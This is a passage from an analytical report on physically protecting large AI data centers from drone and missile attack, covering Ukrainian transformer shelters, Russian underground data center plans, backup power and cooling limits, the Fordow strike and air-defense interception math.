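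Both officials have an interest in defending the program, but the parliamentary commission, which criticized its costs, also judged Level II shelters effective. It found one recorded case of a missile piercing a Level II shelter and destroying the transformer inside. Several other transformers were lost where the shelters were unfinished. The International Energy Agency attributes Ukraine's success in withstanding some recent attacks to both barriers and air defense.

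The margin of safety is shrinking. Sukhomlyn says the drones can now carry up to 90 kg of explosive, up from 40 to 50 kg. By the cube-root rule, a given blast pressure reaches about 26 percent farther when the charge doubles, so a screen that stood four meters from the concrete would need to stand about five meters away to keep the pressure on the concrete the same.

Level I protection has become less effective as Russian drones have become more accurate. Serhiy Nahornyak, a member of parliament's energy committee, said in November 2026 that transformers protected only by gabions were burning, while Russia was not attacking the concrete shelters. Texty's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) summarizes the interview, in which he also said that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers had concrete protection. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield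 it from Russian attacks* gives a higher figure, more than half by the end of 2025.

The two claims may refer to different sets of transformers. By October 2025 Ukrenergo had enclosed and connected 44 of the 88 transformers in its own building program, or half. Nahornyak was counting every large transformer at 84 substations. Each substation has two or three or more, for a total of at least 170 to 250, and the 69 that both builders together had enclosed by October 2025 would be 27 to 41 percent of them. Builders should have finished more since then, so his figure may be somewhat out of date.

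Sheltering transformers would add little to the cost of a data center. At about 75 MW per transformer, as in Ontiveros and colleagues' example, a 1 GW campus would need 14, plus a spare. Shelters for all 15 would cost $45 million at Ukrenergo's price, or about 0.15 percent of a $30 billion campus. Even at the agency's highest price, they would cost $180 million. American construction might cost more, but the shelters would become a significant expense only if it cost several times as much.

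Data halls with acres of roof are hard to enclose, as are large power plants. Sukhomlyn has said that enclosing a large thermal power plant would take about five years and "a sarcophagus like at the Chornobyl nuclear power plant". His agency protects only selected parts, so that a damaged plant can keep running at reduced output. Ukrenergo has also begun to cover its substations' main control equipment, since a transformer is of little use if nobody can operate the switches around it.

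### What Russia's digital ministry recommends

The business newspaper Kommersant published the main points of the Russian recommendations on October 25, 2026, two weeks after the third strike on Yandex. They apply to data centers that are planned, under construction or already running, whoever owns them, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). SecurityLab's *Серверы уходят в бункеры* (2026) has a fuller account. The ministry sorts critical data centers by how much harm their loss would do:

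| Category | Effect of losing the site | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Disrupts key state functions for an hour or more | Preferably underground, in rock or in a bunker |
| K2 | Disrupts important regional or industry systems for four hours or more | A permanent building above ground |
| K3 | Causes serious losses to individual organizations, but no wide harm to the state | An ordinary building |

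Builders choosing a site should consider how far it is from the national border, airfields, energy facilities, transport hubs and major highways. Some of these probably matter because they are targets themselves. A site far from energy facilities may have difficulty getting a large power supply.

Existing data centers should be harder to see from the air and have several layers of defense, including barriers, anti-drone nets, sensors that detect approaching aircraft, and electronic warfare equipment that interferes with drones. Reinforced structures should protect the server halls, cooling and power supply from fragments and blast, since a site needs all three to run.

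The ministry also wants operators to spread data and computing across separate locations, so that damage to one building does not stop a whole service. A single coordination center would connect operators with the defense ministry, the emergencies ministry, the National Guard and the emergency services.

The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that some operators were already installing anti-drone netting after a series of attacks, most recently on Federal Tax Service facilities in the Nizhny Novgorod region.

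Industry participants expect the measures to raise providers' prices by about 10 percent before inflation. Some experts put the extra capital cost of shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections at 5 to 10 percent of a data center's value. On a $30 billion AI campus, that would be $1.5 billion to $3 billion. The true share might be lower, because chips make up so much of an AI campus's cost and their price doesn't affect the cost of protection. The chief executive of OBIT, a data center operator, suggested using small corporate sites or containerized units as reserve capacity, and said these take 6 to 12 months to set up.

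The public accounts omit what size of warhead a wall should withstand, which measures will become compulsory and when owners must comply. The categories are based on harm to the state, so a campus that only trained AI models might fall into K3 and qualify for an ordinary building, even if its chips were worth billions of dollars and Russia could not replace them.

### Backup power and fuel

If barriers don't protect the substation, the campus has to run on stored energy. Its batteries last only minutes. Running at 1 GW for a full day would take 24,000 megawatt-hours, more than 140 times what the batteries hold.

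Large diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons of fuel for each megawatt-hour, so a 1 GW campus running at full power would use about 1.7 million gallons a day. The usual 24 to 48 hours of stored fuel would be 1.7 million to 3.4 million gallons. Once that ran out, the campus would need around 190 tanker trucks a day, or one every eight minutes. Those deliveries would be difficult to arrange in peacetime and harder in a war, when the army would also want the fuel.

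An operator can make its backup fuel last longer by stopping training and running only the storage, the network and the most urgent work. At a tenth of full power, a two-day supply lasts about 20 days. The campus would need a way to move either fuel or electricity between pods, because each generator usually draws on its own tank.

A single hit can't destroy all the fuel if it is spread over some 300 tanks. The tanks still need to be some distance from the halls, or behind fire walls, because burning diesel threatens the servers.

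Many campuses have a second connection to the grid, which helps most if the two lines take different routes and come from different substations. But the lines run for many kilometers beyond the fence, and Kurylenko (2026), in *Повністю захистити ЛЕП неможливо*, reports from Ukraine that power lines cannot be fully protected. If both lines end at the same substation on the campus, the second line doesn't help when that substation is hit.

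An on-site gas plant frees the campus from the grid but makes it depend on a pipeline, and few sites store enough gas to run for long without one. The plant is also a large outdoor target. An executive at DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, has said air defense may be the only effective way to protect thermal plants from missiles.

A nuclear plant would solve the fuel problem, because a reactor runs for a year or more between refuelings, and its thick concrete containment offers some protection. But the transformers and switches that carry its electricity out are in the open. Nahornyak says Ukraine's Khmelnytskyi and Rivne nuclear plants are producing less electricity than they could because the grid around them is poorly protected. A company might also hesitate to put a reactor next to a likely target, and the operator might shut the reactor down as a precaution whenever drones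 approached.

### Spare transformers

If the substation is badly damaged, a spare transformer matters more than extra diesel. The average wait for a new transformer was 128 weeks in a 2025 Wood Mackenzie survey. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* reports that only two US plants can make the large transformers that the most important data centers need. It recommends a national reserve of key grid components.

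Ukrenergo built up a stock of spare transformers, partly with foreign loans and grants, and can replace those it loses. Ukraine's regional power companies have hardly any spares, Kharchenko says.

Buying spare transformers early makes financial sense. A $30 billion campus has about $20 billion of computing hardware, which loses about $11 million in value every day if it is useful for five years, whether or not it has power. Over a 128-week wait for a new transformer, that comes to almost $10 billion. The $3 million shelter that might have saved the transformer costs about as much as the hardware loses in seven hours. Not every hit would shut down the whole site, but a spare could pay for itself even if it restored only a small part of the power.

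A spare transformer should not stand beside the ones it is meant to replace, because the same explosion could destroy them all. A spare in a separate shelter, or at another site within reach of heavy transport, takes longer to bring into use than an extra unit that is already connected (N+1), but it is much more likely to survive.

### Cooling, and why ordinary backup fails

Cooling systems, like power systems, can have backup equipment. This can be extra pumps and fans, or two complete loops of pipe, so that one carries the heat away while the other is under repair. For protection against attack, the loops should follow different routes to separate cooling plants, with valves that close off a broken section before all the water drains out.

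Stored cold water can cool a large data center only briefly if the cooling system fails. Warming 10,000 cubic meters of water, enough to fill four Olympic swimming pools, by 10 degrees Celsius would absorb the heat from 770 MW of servers for about nine minutes. After that the servers have to shut down, even if all the generators are running and fully fueled.

Designers usually size backup systems for a failed power line outside the site, with everything inside still working, and assume that failures have separate causes. If the grid has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day, and the generators have a 1 in 100 chance of not starting, the chance of losing both that day is 1 in 10,000. That calculation doesn't hold in an attack, which can damage the substation, the generators and the cooling plant within minutes of each other.

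Damage to both power and cooling can also disable more pods than damage to either one alone. Suppose an attack leaves 80 percent of the pods with power and 40 percent with cooling. If the damage is random, only about 32 percent have both. Connections between pods could raise that to 40 percent by sending the surviving cooling to pods that still have power. Spare diesel would not raise it further, because cooling is the limit. An electrical fault or a leak can spread through the connections, so they need switches and valves that isolate the damage quickly.

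A defender can improve these odds by spreading generators and cooling plants around the campus, with walls between them. Portable generators and chillers also help if the owner stores them elsewhere and has already built connections for them. DTEK has put most of its effort into fast repair, spending almost 10 billion hryvnias (about $240 million) to restore its thermal plants between 2022 and 2024.

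### Direct hits by heavy missiles

Much less of this protection helps when a missile with a 450 kg warhead hits the building itself, because there is no standoff distance to weaken the blast.

Ukrainian officials are more hopeful. Shmyhal has said that Level II shelters also withstood missile hits, though he did not say what kind of missiles or how directly they struck. In August 2026 he claimed that new protection helps even after ballistic missile hits, cutting repairs from months to a week. ZN.UA's *Допомагає навіть після прильоту балістики* (2026) quotes him but does not describe the design or provide independent evidence. If he is right, the new protection reduces the damage from a ballistic missile but does not prevent it.

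The National Research Council's *Blast Effects on Buildings and People* (2003), which concerns terrorist bombs, concludes that protecting a building against every possible threat is prohibitively costly and probably impossible. Stopping a heavy missile would require a roof over acres of data halls, built to the sort of standard that Ukraine could not afford to finish around a few transformers.

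## Building underground

Enough earth or rock can stop a heavy missile that would break through any affordable concrete roof. But a gigawatt campus draws as much electricity as a large city and turns nearly all of it into heat, so some of its equipment has to stay at the surface however deep the servers are buried.

### Three kinds of underground site

The simplest kind of underground building is a shallow covered one. Builders dig a pit, put up a concrete structure in it and cover it with a few meters of soil. A well-designed cover has a thick concrete slab near the top, to set off a weapon early, and soil underneath to absorb the shock. Without the slab, a bomb may penetrate the soil before it explodes, and soil passes more of the energy into the building than air would.

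Covering an underground data center with soil puts a heavy load on its roof. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) describes an American company's plan to fit up to 1,000 MW of servers underground on 30 acres. Nobody has built such a facility, and the company hopes for its first deals in Virginia in 2027. Three meters of soil over 30 acres would weigh about 660,000 tonnes, or more than five tonnes per square meter of roof.

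Reusing a mine or military bunker avoids most of the digging, but the owner has to accept the existing depth, ceiling height and doorways, and the nearby power lines.

The third kind is a new cavern deep under rock. Engineers can choose the site and depth, but rock can span only a limited width without support, so they usually excavate long parallel halls with thick rock walls between them. To get 30 acres of floor in halls 20 meters wide, they would need about six kilometers of tunnel. If the halls were ten meters high, crews would remove about 1.2 million cubic meters of rock, weighing over three million tonnes.

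The table gives rough expectations for the server halls only. Equipment at the surface gets no benefit from the depth.

| Kind of site | Typical cover | Attack drones | Missiles with ordinary warheads | Penetrating weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow covered building | 2–10 m of soil and concrete | Protected | Protected against many, if the roof is designed for them | Mostly unprotected | Unprotected against a direct hit |
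| Reused mine or bunker | A few meters to 100 m or more | Protected | Usually protected | Depends on depth and rock | Mostly unprotected against a direct hit |
| Deep cavern | 50 m to several hundred meters of rock | Protected | Protected | Protected against all but the heaviest, and against those too if deep enough | Might survive at several hundred meters |

How much protection a buried site gives depends on its depth and on the kind of drone attacking it, as Maxim Lagutin, a Russian data-protection consultant, told the Moscow city news agency. A building buried at shallow depth is a poor investment against an air force. According to published figures, a common 900 kg penetrating bomb can go through nearly two meters of reinforced concrete, and many countries have bombs of that type.

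### What happened at Fordow

The main test of a deep site against the heaviest penetrating weapon is the American attack on Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Most published estimates put its halls 80 to 90 meters below the surface. On June 22, 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs, weighing a total of about 163 tonnes, on Fordow and two more on the enrichment plant at Natanz.

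Public estimates usually put the GBU-57's penetration at about 60 meters of earth, and less in hard rock. If that is right, one bomb could not have reached the halls by going straight down through the mountain. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said four days later that the bombs had entered through ventilation openings. Iran had tried to cover these with concrete shortly before the attack. According to Caine, most of the damage inside came from blast traveling through the tunnels.

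Officials disagreed about the results:

| Date in 2025 | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| June 22 | President Donald Trump | Iran's main enrichment facilities were "completely and totally obliterated" |
| June 24 | Leaked preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, made with low confidence | Iran's nuclear program was set back by months; the underground structures had not collapsed |
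| June 25 | CIA director John Ratcliffe | The program was severely damaged, and several key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| June 26 | Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working |
| June 29 | Grossi again | Iran could be enriching uranium again within months |
| July 2 | The Pentagon | The program was set back by one to two years |

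Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Grossi's two statements are compatible, because the machines at Fordow could be broken while Iran had others it could install elsewhere. The other assessments' estimates of months or years also refer mainly to the national program. A data center owner would care more about how soon the damaged site could work again, which these estimates don't directly show.

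Evidence about the inside of the plant was also thin. Satellites could photograph the holes in the mountain but not the halls, and Grossi's inspectors had not returned to Fordow by the end of 2025. Grossi inferred the damage from the power of the bombs and the fragility of centrifuges. His inference is strong, since centrifuges spin around a thousand times a second and a violent shock or sudden loss of power can wreck them. It is fairly likely that the plant stopped working while much of the rock structure around it survived.

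AI servers would probably tolerate shaking better than centrifuges. They have few moving parts, and engineers can mount the racks on springs, as the US military did with whole buildings inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. A blast down a tunnel would still break the servers, and smaller shocks could crack coolant pipes or cut fiber-optic cables.

Greater depth seems to help. The United States struck another Iranian nuclear site, Isfahan, with cruise missiles instead of the GBU-57. CNN reported that Caine told senators the tunnels there were too deep for the bomb to be effective. The damage visible from above was to surface buildings and tunnel entrances.

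An attacker can also make a site hard to use by cutting off access, without destroying the site itself. The day after the American strike, Israel said it had hit the routes leading to Fordow. A data center with a blocked entrance might run for a while, but nobody could bring in fuel, spare parts or a new shift of staff. Owners can reduce this risk by building several entrances far apart and storing food, tools and spare parts inside.

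Shelter designers have standard ways to protect the openings. An entrance tunnel can continue past the door to a dead end, so that a blast wave travels past the door instead of hitting it squarely. Heavier doors farther in divide the site into compartments. Blast valves in the ventilation ducts close within a fraction of a second when the pressure rises.

These measures work best on a site that needs only a few small openings. Fordow held fewer than 3,000 centrifuges and probably needed a few megawatts of power at most. A buried gigawatt campus would need hundreds of times as much power and cooling, so its openings would have to be far larger.

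### Getting a gigawatt of heat out

Water is the most practical way to carry heat out of a cavern. The flow it takes depends on the heat, the temperature rise of the water, and the 4,186 joules needed to warm one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius:

Flow = heat / (4,186 × temperature rise)

Removing 1 GW of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees takes a flow of 1,000,000,000 watts / 41,860 joules per kilogram, or about 23,900 kilograms a second. That is about 24 cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. At three meters a second, the water would need two pipes, each over three meters wide, one to carry it out and one to bring it back. Letting the water warm by 20 degrees would halve the flow needed to remove the same heat.

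Air is a much worse coolant, because it holds so little heat. Carrying off 1 GW with a 10-degree rise would take about 83,000 cubic meters of air a second. If the air moved at ten meters a second, which is a strong wind, the outlet shafts would need a combined area of two acres, and so would the inlets. Blast valves could not close openings of that size.

The surrounding rock absorbs little heat. After a year, a cavern wall kept 20 degrees warmer than the granite behind it would pass only about five watts per square meter into the rock. To lose 1 GW through the rock, a campus would need around 190 square kilometers of wall.

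If damage shut down the surface cooling plant, a 1 GW underground facility would need about two million cubic meters of stored cold water for one day of cooling, assuming the water warmed by 10°C. Norway's Gjøvik Olympic Cavern Hall, an ice hockey arena inside a mountain, required excavating about 140,000 cubic meters of rock, so the reservoir would need the space of nearly 15 such arenas.

In most places, then, the water has to go to a large field of fans or cooling towers at the surface, where drones can reach them. Evaporative cooling needs smaller equipment but uses about 0.4 cubic meters of water a second for 1 GW. A site beside a deep fjord or cold sea is best because it can use seawater directly, through an underwater intake and outlet, and doesn't need a large field of fans.

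A site's electrical substation can go underground, like the 500,000-volt one that opened in Tokyo in 2000, but the transmission lines that feed it still cross open country for many kilometers. Generators are harder to bury than transformers. Diesels producing 1 GW at full load would need roughly 1,500 cubic meters of air a second for combustion alone, and would fill a tunnel with hot, poisonous exhaust if a flue failed.

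An attack on the surface plant of a buried data center would stop the computing, perhaps for months, but leave about $20 billion of computing hardware intact on a $30 billion campus. This matters most to a country like Russia, which can replace a cooling tower much more easily than a shipment of Nvidia chips. The owner could also concentrate barriers and air defense on the cooling plant, the substation and the entrances instead of protecting acres of data hall roof.

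### Underground data centers today

Few companies build underground, according to *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). Most existing sites serve customers who want secure storage or belong to owners who found a convenient underground space with cheap cooling. The power figures below are approximate, and the Lefdal figure is the site's potential capacity, not its current use.

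| Site | Kind | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Jerusalem, Israel | New construction, about 50 m down | Not published |
| Lefdal, Norway | Former olivine mine, cooled by fjord water | Up to about 200 MW |
| Green Mountain, Rennesøy, Norway | Former NATO ammunition store, cooled by fjord water | About 26 MW |
| Bahnhof's Pionen, Stockholm, Sweden | Former civil defense shelter under 30 m of granite | About 1.5 MW |
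| Infomaniak D4, Geneva, Switzerland | New covered building below a residential district | About 1.7 MW |
| Iron Mountain, Boyers, Pennsylvania, United States | Former limestone mine, about 67 m down | Around 15 MW |
| Tencent, Gui'an, China | New tunnels in a hillside, with other buildings outside | Not published |

Tencent's site may be the largest. The company designed the whole complex for about 300,000 servers, which would draw roughly 90 to 150 MW at 300 to 500 watts each. Only part of the complex is inside the hill, so the underground part would draw less.

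Other small sites are already running or planned. The trade site ServerNews lists a Russian cloud company's data center in a former Soviet military bunker at Korolyov, near Moscow, where heavy airtight metal doors separate the compartments. In Sweden, Bahnhof plans another data center in a wartime bomb shelter in Gothenburg, and Scandinavian Data Centers wants to use a former underground arms factory.

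These underground data centers are small compared with an AI campus. Even at its full planned size, Lefdal would have a fifth of the power of a gigawatt campus. Colossus 1, an AI data center on the surface in Memphis, already has 340 MW of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*. That is more than 200 times as much as Pionen has.

None of the seven sites in the table was built primarily to train large AI models. Lefdal comes closest. Since 2025 it has housed Olivia, a Norwegian research supercomputer with 304 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which scientists use for AI among other things. Olivia is evidence that AI chips work well in a mine. But it is far smaller than a frontier training campus such as Colossus 1, which has computing power equivalent to 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so it doesn't show that a campus of that size would fit in a mine.

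Old bunkers are particularly unsuited to training hardware. According to the Uptime Institute, current Nvidia racks draw 130 kW or more each, with liquid cooling and oversized power equipment, in halls that use tens of megawatts. Each rack weighs well over a tonne. Pionen's entire cooling capacity could cool about 11 of these racks.

This may change, because the United Arab Emirates is considering some underground construction for its planned 5 GW AI project (Warner, 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*).

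### Russia's bunkers and coal pits

Russia's discussion of underground data centers moved quickly after the October strikes on Yandex. On October 14, 2026, Valery Ermakov, a senior executive at the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom, called for a "doomsday data center". Kommersant described it as a protected store of backups that companies could use to restore their services after an attack.

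An underground store for copies of data avoids most of the heat problem, because disks and tape use little power when nobody is reading them. The site could therefore be deep and have small openings. Such a store would have prevented much of the permanent data loss in 2026, but it would not keep a service running during an attack or replace the computers that train AI.

The next day Ilya Seredyuk, governor of the Kemerovo region, proposed building underground on a much larger scale. His region, also called the Kuzbass, is Russia's main coal-mining area and is more than 3,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Seredyuk suggested lowering a solid concrete building into a disused open coal pit, which he said would save on construction and cooling, Kommersant reported. The data centers could be 300 meters down, beneath restored land, and cooled with groundwater.

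Besides offering protection, putting a data center in a worked-out pit would give a coal company a use for the pit and perhaps a customer for its coal. Coal companies have to pay to restore these pits, and the Russian energy ministry expects 70 percent of the industry's businesses to lose money in 2026.

The local news site VSE42.ru relayed three objections from the trade publication Oil and Capital:

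- When a mine closes and the pumps stop, groundwater rises. It washes out fine particles, so the ground sinks and foundations shift. The water also contains salts, heavy metals and gases that corrode the structure.
- Coal dust left in old workings can heat up and ignite when air reaches it. These fires may smolder for years, giving off poisonous gas, and are almost impossible to spot from the surface.
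- The sides of a pit can collapse without warning, and old maps may not show every cavity.

Some of these objections apply more to underground mine shafts than to the open pits Seredyuk had in mind, but walls and groundwater are problems in both, and coal fires can start in open seams too. Cooling is another weakness of the plan. A 10 MW site would need about a quarter of a cubic meter of water a second, which a wet pit might supply, but a gigawatt campus would need a hundred times as much. Dirty water would first have to go through treatment or heat exchangers.

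A depth of 300 meters would also not protect the building by itself. If workers filled the whole pit above the building, the roof would have to carry about 540 tonnes per square meter, a hundred times the load from three meters of soil. If they added only a thin cover, the building would have little protection from a weapon falling from above. The public descriptions of the plan don't make clear which Seredyuk meant.

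Analysts also disagree about cost. Denis Patrikeev of iKS-Consulting estimated that a buried data center would cost 30 to 40 percent more than a comparable one on the surface. The analyst Eldar Murtazin told the Russian press that such projects would cost several times as much, according to Lenta.ru. The estimates are not directly comparable, because Patrikeev was discussing Rostelecom's plans in general and Murtazin was discussing the coal pits.

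By November, Rostelecom was in talks with Nornickel, a mining company with long experience working underground, about building a data center together. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026), which draws on the newspaper Vedomosti, describes three levels of protection: a backup site with copies of the data, computing spread over several distant locations, and finally burial. Sources told Vedomosti that an underground site could withstand drones and "certain missile strikes", a description that doesn't specify how deep the site would be. Patrikeev expects state bodies and large companies to be the main customers.

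The government supports the idea, partly because it fears losing the industry to other countries. On November 12 Maksut Shadaev, the digital minister, said he would rather see data centers go underground than relocate. According to the news site Pronedra, he also estimated that about 80 percent of them are in Moscow, where the grid is short of capacity. On December 1, Vesti reported, he said the ministry was looking at places with available gas or coal power, including former coal pits, and would offer the projects to business. The energy ministry is separately working on a program for data centers in coal-mining regions.

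These are still proposals, and neither the Nornickel talks nor the ministers' statements have produced a published capacity in megawatts or an opening date. The choice of sites seems to depend at least as much on spare electricity as on rock. Sites in the Kuzbass may get more protection from their distance from Ukraine than from being underground.

### Upkeep and new hardware

Water causes trouble in almost any underground site. It seeps through cracks in the rock, so the owner needs drains and pumps, and the pumps need their own backup power. Water also condenses from the air onto cold surfaces. At 25 degrees Celsius and 50 percent relative humidity, this happens on any surface colder than about 14 degrees. Rock in northern Europe is often colder than that, so owners line or insulate the walls and run dehumidifiers.

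Fire is more dangerous underground because smoke has few ways out, and firefighters may have to enter through the tunnel staff are using to escape. Soot, which worried specialists after the Yandex strikes, could spread far through a shared tunnel. Separate air supplies and fire doors help, but each extra air supply may need another opening.

Maintenance is slower when everything has to come through a tunnel. A gigawatt campus with 770 MW of servers would have about 5,900 racks of 130 kW. If the owner replaced them every five years, workers would bring in three new racks and remove three old ones on an average day, along with pumps, pipes and cables. One blocked ramp would stop all this work.

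Expansion is harder still. An owner can add another hall next to the last one on the surface, but underground, crews would have to blast rock close to running servers, which creates dust and vibration. The practical alternative is to excavate spare halls at the start and leave them empty until the company needs them.

The spare halls are difficult to design because each new generation of racks has drawn much more power. An air-cooled rack of Nvidia's H100 chips typically drew about 40 kW. The racks that followed drew about 130 kW and needed liquid cooling, and in 2025 Nvidia announced one for 2027 that would draw about 600 kW. At 600 kW each, fewer than 1,300 racks would use all 770 MW. A cavern designed for the earlier racks might have far more floor space than it needed, and pipes and cables too small for the new ones.

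According to ServerNews, an underground data center is expected to last 15 to 20 years, long enough for three or four generations of chips. Owners can prepare for later chips by making the tunnels wide, leaving room for bigger pipes and keeping the electrical equipment separate from the rock structure. But they would still have to fix the shape of the halls before anyone had designed most of the machines that would go in them.

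## Air defense around a single site

Barriers and burial leave some equipment exposed, especially the cooling plant and the power supply. Air defense is meant to stop weapons before they reach the site. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had modern American and South Korean systems when the war with Iran began. It reported shooting down more than 90% of the drones it detected, but drones still hit two of Amazon's data centers there.

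### How an engagement works

The first step is detection. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low-flying aircraft until they are fairly close. The distance in kilometers at which a radar can first see one is roughly:

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the aircraft, both in meters. A radar on a 20-meter mast could detect a drone flying at 50 meters from about 48 kilometers away, if no hills or buildings were in between. A Shahed takes about 15 minutes to cover that distance, and a cruise missile about three. Ballistic missiles climb high enough for radars to detect them from hundreds of kilometers away, and satellites can detect the launch, but a flight across the Gulf lasts only a few minutes.

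Defenders need other sensors as well to detect small drones launched nearby, and Ernst describes the limits of each. Receivers can pick up the identification signal that legal drones broadcast, but many dangerous drones don't broadcast one. Radar can find those drones if it has a clear line of sight and operators have tuned it for the site. Cameras can confirm what a detected object is in good weather. Microphones are cheap but unreliable in noisy places, such as a campus full of cooling fans.

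Next, the defenders track the object to work out what it is and where it is going. They can ignore weapons headed for the sea or empty desert, and they have to avoid shooting their own side. Iran launched more than 430 ballistic missiles on the first day of the war, according to JINSA, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, and defenders had to distinguish them from the many friendly aircraft and interceptors in the air.

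The crew then chooses a weapon, ideally the cheapest one that can reach the target in time. After firing, they check whether the target is destroyed and, if it isn't, fire again if they can. This check saves ammunition. If each shot has an 80 percent chance of success, a crew that always fires twice uses 100 shots on 50 drones, while a crew that fires again only after a miss uses about 60 and lets the same number of drones through. There is rarely time to wait when the target is a ballistic missile, so crews often fire two interceptors together.

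Where the wreckage lands also matters. If a gun hits a drone directly above a data hall, the drone's explosive and fuel can still fall on the roof.

### The layers and what each is for

No single weapon suits every threat, so defenders combine several. The prices below are rounded public estimates for one shot.

| Layer | Mainly used against | Typical reach | Cost of one shot | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
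| Jamming | Drones that rely on radio or satellite signals | A few kilometers or more | Almost nothing | No effect on drones that don't need the signal |
| Guns | Drones, some cruise missiles | 2–4 km | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per burst | Each gun covers a small area |
| Interceptor drones | Propeller-driven drones | Up to tens of kilometers | $2,000–5,000 for simple types, over $100,000 for some jet-powered ones | Simple types are too slow to catch missiles |
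| Lasers | Drones | Up to about 10 km | A few dollars of electricity | Cloud and dust; one target at a time |
| Guided rockets and short-range missiles | Drones, cruise missiles, aircraft | 5–40 km | About $30,000 to over $1 million | Little use against ballistic missiles |
| Patriot-class missiles | Ballistic and cruise missiles, aircraft | Tens of kilometers | About $4 million | Scarce |
| THAAD-class missiles | Ballistic missiles at high altitude | About 200 km | About $15 million | Very scarce; cannot engage drones or cruise missiles |

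Jammers block the link between a drone and its pilot or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. They can also interfere with nearby equipment. Many data centers set their clocks by satellite, so one near a jammer would need clocks that keep accurate time without the signal.

A gun with a four-kilometer range can reach a Shahed for about 78 seconds before it arrives, but a cruise missile for only 16. Interceptor drones can meet a Shahed farther out. Ukraine now relies on them, and its government reported that the country was making around 1,000 a day by the end of 2025. Lasers are newer, and Israel's military received its first operational Iron Beam laser in December 2025. A laser has to stay on each drone for several seconds, so it can stop only a few drones in a large group.

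Cancian and Park write in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that the Gulf states shot at drones mostly with helicopters, airplanes and short-range ground-based weapons. American forces also had purpose-built weapons such as the Coyote interceptor and the APKWS guided rocket. Janes reported that Britain sent Kuwait the short-range Rapid Sentry system.

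The two most expensive layers, Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), defend against missiles. Patriot's current interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal. THAAD intercepts ballistic missiles higher up and farther away, so Patriot can still try to hit any that THAAD misses. The 198 THAAD interceptors that the United States fired in the first 16 days of the war were worth $3 billion, or about $15 million each, according to Cronkite News (2026). The UAE also has the South Korean Cheongung-II, which has a similar role to Patriot.

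The cheaper layers could therefore protect a campus fairly well if Shaheds were the only threat. Defending it against ballistic missiles would require Patriot or a similar system, and governments control who can buy those.

### How many get through

A simple formula gives the expected number of leakers. If n weapons attack, each faces k shots, and each shot has a probability p of destroying its target, then:

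Expected leakers = n × (1 − p)^k

Suppose 50 drones attack and each shot has a probability p of 0.8 of stopping its target. With two shots at each drone, the chance that a drone survives is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so on average two get through. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96^50, or 87 percent. With three shots at each drone, the average falls to 0.4 and the chance that at least one gets through falls to 33 percent.

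Even a good defense will probably let something through when the attack is large. Barriers and separate compartments therefore remain useful behind it.

The formula assumes that shots are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. But shots at the same target often fail for a shared reason, such as a broken radar, bad weather or a crew that has mistaken the drone for something else. If p is 0.85 on nine nights out of ten and 0.35 on the tenth, the average is still 0.8, but two shots at each drone leave 3.1 leakers on average instead of 2, and three shots leave 1.5 instead of 0.4. The third shot stops a smaller share of the drones that get past the first two because on the bad night it tends to fail for the same reason as the earlier shots.

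Defenders can also run out of shots. The table shows a site that can fire 100 times before the attackers arrive, with p at 0.8. The crew cannot tell decoys from armed drones.

| Attack | Shots at each | Expected armed leakers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 armed drones | 2 | 2 |
| 50 armed drones and 50 decoys | 1 | 10 |
| 100 armed drones | 1 | 20 |
| 150 armed drones | 1 at 100 of them, none at the other 50 | 70 |

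When the number of armed drones doubles, ten times as many get through. Because of this effect, called saturation, a defender's record against small attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against large ones. Decoys have a similar effect and cost less, and Russia regularly sends them with its Shahed drones. Better sensors help because a crew that can identify the decoys can save its shots for the armed drones.

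### What the Gulf states reported

The UAE published unusually detailed figures in the first ten days of the war. The table's UAE figures come from two Janes reports, both cited as Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, and from Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). Qatar's figure is from Janes.

| Country and period | Weapon | Detected | Intercepted | Claimed rate |
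|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, February 28 | Drones | 209 | 195 | 93% |
| UAE, to March 8 | Drones | 1,422 | 1,342 | 94% |
| UAE, to March 8 | Cruise missiles | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| UAE, February 28 | Ballistic missiles | 137 | 132; five fell in the sea | 96–100% |
| UAE, to March 10 | Ballistic missiles | 262 | 241; 19 fell in the sea and two on land | 92–99% |
| Qatar, reported April 1 | Cruise missiles | 3 | 2; the third hit an oil tanker | 67% |

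The ranges of interception rates for ballistic missiles depend on whether air defense crews tried and failed to intercept the missiles that fell in the sea or chose not to fire at them. Binnie puts the interception rate on March 10 at 95 percent.

Over nine days, the defenders intercepted 94 percent of the drones, but not the other 80. If 50 drones attacked one campus and the defenders stopped them at that rate, about three would get through, and the chance of at least one getting through would be about 94 percent.

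Jean-Loup Samaan of the National University of Singapore told Breaking Defense that drones did better than missiles because they fly low and can change course, which makes them hard to detect, and because most Gulf air defense systems were designed for missiles and rockets. Andreas Krieg of King's College London added that Iran had hit some early warning radars and that the defenders seemed to be saving interceptors for ballistic missiles.

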